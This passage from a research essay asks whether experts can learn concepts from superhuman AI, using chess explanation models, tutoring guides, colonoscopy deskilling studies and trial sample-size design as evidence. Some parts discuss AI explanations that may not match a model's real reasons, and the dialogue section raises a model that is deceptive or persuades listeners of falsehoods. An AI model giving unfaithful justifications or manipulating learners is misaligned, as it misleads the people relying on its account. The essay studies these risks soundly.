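If a pawn move greatly lowers the score for Black's king safety and barely changes the other scores, the commentary should discuss the king. This bases the commentary on the position, but the concept whose score changed may not be the reason the engine preferred the move. The system can also only discuss concepts that someone has already named.

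Bhaskar and colleagues connected the two kinds of model more closely in QUEEN, which lets a small language model draw on the activations of a Leela network as it writes each word. They first trained QUEEN to answer questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces can give check. They then had it explain the positions that would follow three promising moves, and used another language model to merge these into one explanation of the original position. They trained QUEEN on the merged version if Stockfish rated its main line no worse than the original's. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same online scale.

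QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the explanations, and it gave QUEEN only 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, partly because QUEEN described tactics that were not there. Sol gave its own explanations 3.61, though it may well favour its own style. On tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move was sound 91.6 per cent of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 68.8 per cent of the time. A student would therefore often see a good move with a flawed justification. Because the judge was a language model, the scores don't show whether chess players would learn from the explanations.

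### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model's explanation of a chess move can differ from its actual reason for choosing it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, looked for signs of this in 200 endgame puzzles by testing how easily the chosen move could be recovered from the explanation. Recovery was easy when the explanation contained explicit hints about the move and much harder when those hints were removed. Under the strictest conditions, the explanation added little information beyond the board position. Mentions of familiar endgame patterns could make a move easier to recover, but they did not reliably make it more likely to be correct.

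An explanation of a decision can be useful even if it isn't the reason the decision was made. A coach may choose a move by instinct and think of an explanation afterwards, and the student can still learn from it if it is true of the position and applies to similar ones.

Whether an explanation depends on what the chess network computed matters more when the goal is to find knowledge that only the machine has. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about chess. If the model's explanation doesn't depend on the network's computation, the student gets the machine's move with a reason drawn from human chess writing. Researchers could check for this by changing the position so that the stated reason no longer holds. If the network still rates the move well above the alternatives, the explanation has probably missed something.

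### Advice inferred from what experts do

Language models may also be able to describe a skill from examples. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to describe how the experts think.

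They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths, and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each novice read one of several guides, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guide | Average shortfall from the expert's score |
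|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with the conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, with the conversations and no limit | −0.09 |

The novices with the best guide, which GPT-4o wrote, scored about as well as the experts. But their advantage over novices with the interview-based guide came mainly from higher scores for caring, and the small difference in usefulness could be due to chance. GPT-4o's guide had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, while the interview-based guide included encouragement only among long lists of options. The result may therefore mean that novices follow an instruction to be kind when it is prominent. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although the researchers report consistent findings with other language models.

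The best guide had at least eight steps, which seems to conflict with the idea that people can manage only two to four rules. The difference may be that a tutor can follow the steps one at a time, whereas the three-move strategy in the Island Game requires a player to imagine the opponent's reply and then apply a second rule to the result. If so, how much a learner has to keep in mind at once matters more than how long the lesson is.

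Although the knowledge in this study came from people, AlphaZero is like the expert tutors in that it can show its skill but not describe it. A researcher could give a language model hundreds of positions, each with AlphaZero's move and a grandmaster's, and ask it how the moves differ. The researcher would then need to test the model's written advice on players.

### New words for machine concepts

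If a network has learned a concept that people lack, there may be no word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining new words. Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. People can then use the word in ordinary requests and see what the model does.

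The demonstrations include one new word for controlling the length of an answer and another for getting more varied answers. In both cases, people taught a human idea to a machine. Using new words to teach people a machine's ideas is still only a proposal.

Muggleton and colleagues have some indirect evidence on whether a new term helps learners. In their experiment with family trees, 78 students answered questions about sets of logical rules. Defining "great-grandparent" in terms of mothers and fathers takes eight rules, but only three with an extra term meaning "parent". The extra term seemed to help only in the hardest version of the task, and even there the effect could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

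Students who could correctly name what the rules described did much better. On the rules for "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But asking students for a name before the questions instead of afterwards did not raise their scores, so naming the rules correctly may be more a result of understanding them than a cause.

The main risk is that a person and a model will use the same new word for different things. A student might learn a concept's name from five examples and feel sure of its meaning, while the model applies it to many positions that the student would exclude. A fair test would have both the student and the model classify new examples and count how often they agree.

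### Dialogue with a model that tracks the learner

*Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models adapt their explanations to each person, as a human teacher would. Over a long conversation, the model works out what the person knows and uses this to choose what to explain next, while the person comes to understand better how the model works. This approach relies on the model's cooperation, unlike most interpretability methods, which treat the network as an object to take apart.

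Dialogue could help with the limits on what people can hold in mind. A model that detected that a student was forgetting the second half of a strategy could return to it before adding anything new. Callaway's tutor already does a small part of this by basing each correction on what the player has and hasn't uncovered. But it doesn't identify why a player clicked in the wrong place, which a conversation could reveal.

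No controlled experiment has yet shown that such conversations teach people a superhuman model's ideas. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one would be hard to design, because each person's answers change the lesson. They also concede that the approach suits high-stakes safety work poorly if the model might be deceptive. A model that is honest but wrong could also do harm. In the dermatology trials, fluent explanations misled lay people further when the AI had made a mistake, and a model that could predict exactly what its listener would find convincing might mislead them even more.

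### One idea taught in six ways

Schut and colleagues mention in their preprint that people studying AlphaZero's games noticed it tends to advance the pawns at the edges of the board, with moves such as a4 and h4. For example, White can push the h-pawn towards a castled black king. If the pawn gets to h6, it takes away one of the king's escape squares and can remain a problem for Black for the rest of the game. The lessons below are invented examples of how each form might present this idea.

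| Form | Lesson | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | If Black has castled on the king's side, the centre is closed and nothing is urgent, consider advancing the h-pawn. | The player forgets the condition about the centre. |
| Examples without words | The player solves twelve positions, some where h4 is best and some where it fails, and sees the engine's lines. | The player concludes only that engines like pushing edge pawns. |
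| Practice with feedback | The player clicks on each move they want to examine. If they skip h4 where it matters, the program makes them wait and highlights it. | The player starts to examine h4 in every position. |
| Commentary | "The pawn on h5 gains space, and Black's king will have fewer safe squares if it reaches h6." | The engine preferred the move for another reason. |
| New word | A "splinter" is an advanced edge pawn that restricts the enemy king even after the queens have gone. | The player calls every pawn on h6 a splinter. |
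| Dialogue | The model asks what h4 is for. The player expects a quick checkmate, so the model shows an endgame where the pawn still confines the king. | The model misjudges what the player believes, or persuades them of something false. |

The experiments give most support to a short rule or to practice with feedback, and a coach can use both. The coach should also include many positions with an open centre, where Black can answer h4 by attacking in the middle and White may regret the lost time. Callaway's learners kept using their strategy where it had no particular advantage, and a chess player who did that with the h-pawn would lose games.

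## How to test whether an expert has learned from a model

A chess coach can judge a lesson by watching the students' later games. Researchers who teach a concept from a superhuman model need to find out more than that, because students can learn a false idea perfectly well. A convincing test has to answer five questions:

1. Is the description faithful to the model? Researchers can edit the feature in real inputs and check that the output changes as the description predicts.
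2. Is the knowledge true? Something other than the model has to settle this, such as a biopsy, a tablebase or a program trained in a different way.
3. Is it new to experts? Researchers can search the literature and test experts before the lesson.
4. Can people apply it to unseen cases without the model?
5. Does it last? This takes another test on different cases, weeks or months later.

A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. A Go teacher could accurately describe KataGo's evaluation of looped groups and teach it so well that students still used it a year later, but the evaluation would be wrong. The medical students in Vienna got better at spotting keratoses by looking for sun damage, although nobody had confirmed that the network used that sign.

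### Measures that mislead

Agreement with the model is easy to measure, but an expert can raise it by copying the model's mistakes. Suppose a model classifies growths as malignant or benign and is right 80 per cent of the time. Before a lesson, a doctor agrees with it on 70 per cent of the cases it gets right and 30 per cent of those it gets wrong. After the lesson, which passes on one of the model's shortcuts, these figures are 75 and 70 per cent. The doctor's overall agreement rises from 62 to 74 per cent, but the doctor's accuracy falls from 70 to 66 per cent.

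People are also poor judges of their own learning. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people used an AI to check doubtful claims. About 27 per cent of them said they had become better at detecting misinformation, while their measured performance declined. Trust is not a reliable measure of learning either, since explanations raised doctors' trust in the melanoma system without helping them catch its mistakes.

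A model's help can make an expert more accurate, but the gain can disappear when the model is taken away. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites an experiment in which unrestricted AI help raised high-school pupils' scores during maths practice but lowered them in a later test without AI.

The comparison group matters just as much. In Trattner's invented example, people score 70 per cent on a delayed test after practising with AI, 70 after practising without it and 60 after no extra practice. The AI users learned something, but they would have learned as much by practising without the AI.

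### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of doctors working without their AI. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced a program that marks possible polyps on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after.

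The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795 procedures) to 22.4 per cent (of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This could mean that the doctors had begun to rely on the program and searched less carefully without it, but the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but they could not adjust for every difference between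 the earlier and later patients.

One of Budzyń and colleagues' results makes me suspect that the patients differed between the two periods. In the later period, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of cases, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without AI in the earlier period. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the program could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers favour the first explanation, and suggest that such a loss of skill may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials.

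The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. Doctors with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary rates in the next, so some of the fall may be a return to normal.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises further objections, including that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel and found no significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas. The objection about adenomas per colonoscopy is weak, because the number fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the fall narrowly missed significance. Detection of advanced adenomas was unchanged, which is more reassuring for patients, though doctors who search less carefully might miss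 small growths first.

In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that skills can shift when a tool takes over part of a task, but consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. Three of the original researchers responded in the same exchange that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

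A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting rise or fall in polyp detection. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
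|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors kept almost none of their gain once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept more than half, mostly because the three who had found the fewest polyps before AI did few of the procedures in the last phase. By then, they had also gained about 17 more months of experience on average.

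The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. The range of estimates for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. By the usual formula, that requires 1,376 per phase, which is the planned total for both groups combined. Either group alone had about a 50 per cent chance of detecting such a rise.

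The results of both trials could also be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a habit of relying on the program that fades once doctors stop using it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study in which endoscopists with high detection rates continued to improve in procedures without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so neither can separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

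These colonoscopy programs draw a box around a polyp without giving a reason, and none was designed to teach. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and finds that trainees detect more adenomas with AI. It identifies how well they perform without AI afterwards as the priority for future research.

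### Trainees tested without their AI tutor

Randomised studies of AI used for teaching have given mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026), 82 students took a one-hour lesson on judging the depth of tooth decay from X-rays. Half saw each X-ray both plain and with an AI's coloured markings, and the other half saw only the plain version. The next day, the 79 who remained judged 60 tooth surfaces on new X-rays without AI.

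The AI group averaged 27.7 out of 60 and the other group 27.4. Both had scored slightly higher before the lesson, so neither kind of teaching had a visible benefit. The AI group finished about three minutes sooner. The average size of the errors rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.09 in the AI group and 0.12 in the other, but Alkattan and colleagues credit the AI with greater consistency because only the second increase was statistically significant. The AI may still have helped, since the study's 95 per cent interval includes a benefit of nine percentage points.

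In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) had 97 medical students practise removing a simulated brain tumour five times. One group heard spoken corrections from an AI, one had a human instructor, and one saw only their scores after each attempt. By the fifth attempt, the AI group had the best results on a score that the AI calculated. The AI was still correcting them at that point, so the result doesn't show how well they would perform without it.

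All the students then performed a more realistic operation without help. The AI's scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Two surgeons who did not know which group each student belonged to rated the AI group at 4.30 out of 7, the human-taught group at 4.11 and the scores-only group at 3.47. Only the difference between the AI group and the scores-only group was significant. This is reasonable evidence that the students learned something from the AI. However, the surgeons' exact ratings agreed little better than chance, and the 90-minute experiment was too short to test retention. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four such studies with 268 participants and finds, with low certainty, a small advantage for AI over human teaching.

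A test limited to the skills an AI tutor targets can miss other effects of the training, both good and bad. An earlier tutor from the same laboratory trained students on four measures of technique, which an algorithm had picked from a pool of 270 because they best distinguished experts from novices. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, found that the students reached expert levels on all four. They also damaged less healthy tissue, which nobody had taught them directly. But their dominant hand moved more slowly than an expert's, and they removed the tumour more slowly than students who had no tutor.

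### A trial with numbers

Suppose that researchers have extracted a new sign of skin cancer from a model and want to know if dermatologists can learn it. They could randomly assign dermatologists to three groups and give each group four hours with the same training photographs and biopsy results:

- The concept group also sees the model's diagnoses, with the sign named and marked on each photograph.
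- The answers group sees the model's diagnoses without the sign.
- The ordinary-study group works from the photographs, the biopsy results and a textbook, without the model.

If the concept group does best on new cases, the concept probably helped. If the concept and answers groups do equally well and both do better than the ordinary-study group, people learned from the model, but extracting the concept added nothing. The study of the four grandmasters could not distinguish between these possibilities.

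Every participant takes a test of 40 new photographs straight after the lesson and another 40 three months later, both without the model. Half get one set first and half get the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't be mistaken for forgetting. Biopsies provide the correct answers. Some photographs should show the sign on a harmless growth, to identify participants who have started to diagnose cancer whenever they see the sign.

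The same design would work for strong Go players, using positions from the middle of the game. Two programs trained in different ways could judge the moves, and any move that loses less than half a point would count as correct. Go players would be harder to isolate from other AI training, because most of them would study with KataGo over the next three months. Researchers could at least ask them to record how much they used it.

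#### How many people it needs

Let the main comparison be between the concept and answers groups at three months, and suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 60 to 70 per cent correct. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the gain, here 0.10, and σ is the standard deviation of people's test scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of this size.

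Scores vary because some people are better than others and because luck affects each answer. With m cases per person,

σ² = τ² + w / m

where τ is the standard deviation of true skill and w is the variance from luck in a single answer. If true skill varies by 10 points and the average score is 65 per cent, w is 0.65 × 0.35 − 0.10², or 0.2175.

| Cases per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
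| 1 | 357 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Testing each person on more cases helps a great deal at first, then hardly at all, because it reduces the effect of luck on each person's score but not the differences between people. Researchers often make the mistake of treating every answer as independent. A trial of nine people with 40 cases each would miss a real ten-point gain more often than not, even though it would provide the 357 answers they might think are enough.

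An exact calculation gives 26 participants per group instead of 25. To still have 26 if a fifth drop out before the three-month test, the researchers need to recruit about 33 per group, or 99 in all. Dropout can also bias the result, for example if people who found the lessons useless are more likely to leave, so the researchers should report who left and how much their absence could change the result.

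The number of participants needed depends heavily on how much their scores vary. The dental students' scores had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points even with 60 answers each, and with that much variation the trial would need 56 people per group. If participants also took a test before the lessons, and its scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the final ones, adjusting for them would cut the requirement from 25 to about 16.

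#### Why four or twenty experts are not enough

Suppose a trial observes exactly a ten-point advantage for the concept group. With the same assumptions and 40 cases per person, the 95 per cent interval depends on how many people the two groups contain:

| People in the two groups together | Plausible true effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 4 | −43 to +63 |
| 20 | −2 to +22 |
| 52 | +3 to +17 |

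With two people in each group, one unusually good dermatologist could produce the whole result. With twenty people, a benefit would be likely but not certain. A small study can detect a very large effect but can't measure its size precisely. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 radiology residents in three groups, in which those who trained with a computer aid averaged 52 and those who studied alone 38. If each group had four people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 25 points.

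The choice of cases adds uncertainty that testing more people cannot remove. A new sign may help greatly with some growths and not at all with others. If its benefit varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, and everyone sees the same 40 cases, the chance of detecting the gain falls from 80 to under 60 per cent. Drawing each person's 40 cases from a pool of 200 would raise it to about three quarters. Trattner points out that, in general, extra ratings cannot fully compensate for too few distinct items.

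A trial of this size also can't reliably show that a lesson does not work. If the concept and answers groups had identical averages, the 90 per cent interval used for such claims would still run from about −6 to +6 points, so the researchers could not rule out a five-point gain, which might well be worth four hours of a dermatologist's time.

### AI models as stand-in participants

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have asked whether AI models could replace them in these tests. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five human studies with 14 models as the participants. They checked whether the models ranked different kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

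In one of the five studies, Warren and colleagues had taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol, then tested them on new cases. People scored 59.0 per cent with no explanations, 61.4 with causal explanations and 63.6 with counterfactual ones, which show what change would have altered the answer. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the models had already learned the blood-alcohol formula, so they used an invented rule and unlabelled variables instead. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order of the three conditions exactly, and 13 had a positive correlation with it.

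This result is better than chance but less impressive than it sounds, because three conditions can come in only six orders, and half of those correlate positively with the right one. The 14 models also learned from largely the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 14 independent models would be.

Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a stand-in is sure to rank two explanations correctly. If e₁ and e₂ are the model's errors in estimating the average human scores h₁ and h₂, the order is right whenever

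|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

Among people, counterfactual explanations scored only 2.2 points higher than causal ones. If a model overestimated the causal score by five points and the counterfactual score by two, it would wrongly rank causal explanations higher. Asking the model more often would not correct this error, because it would only give a more precise measurement of the model's own ranking.

The models were worse stand-ins for people in a study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier. The differences between explanations were small for the professionals, and two Claude models ranked the explanations partly in reverse. In a text-classification task, the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. The same could easily happen in dermatology or Go if the stand-in already knows what the lesson is supposed to teach.

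The biggest problem for studying learning is that the models had the training examples in their prompts while they answered the test, whereas a person may have to remember a sign three months later. The models also had no long-standing habits to overcome, unlike the grandmaster who saw AlphaZero's pawn advance but didn't trust it enough to play it.

Kenny and colleagues don't expect their method to replace tests on people, but it could save experts' time. A team with six versions of a lesson and access to 60 dermatologists can't test all six properly, but it could use AI models to look for confusing versions, then test the most promising one or two on the dermatologists.
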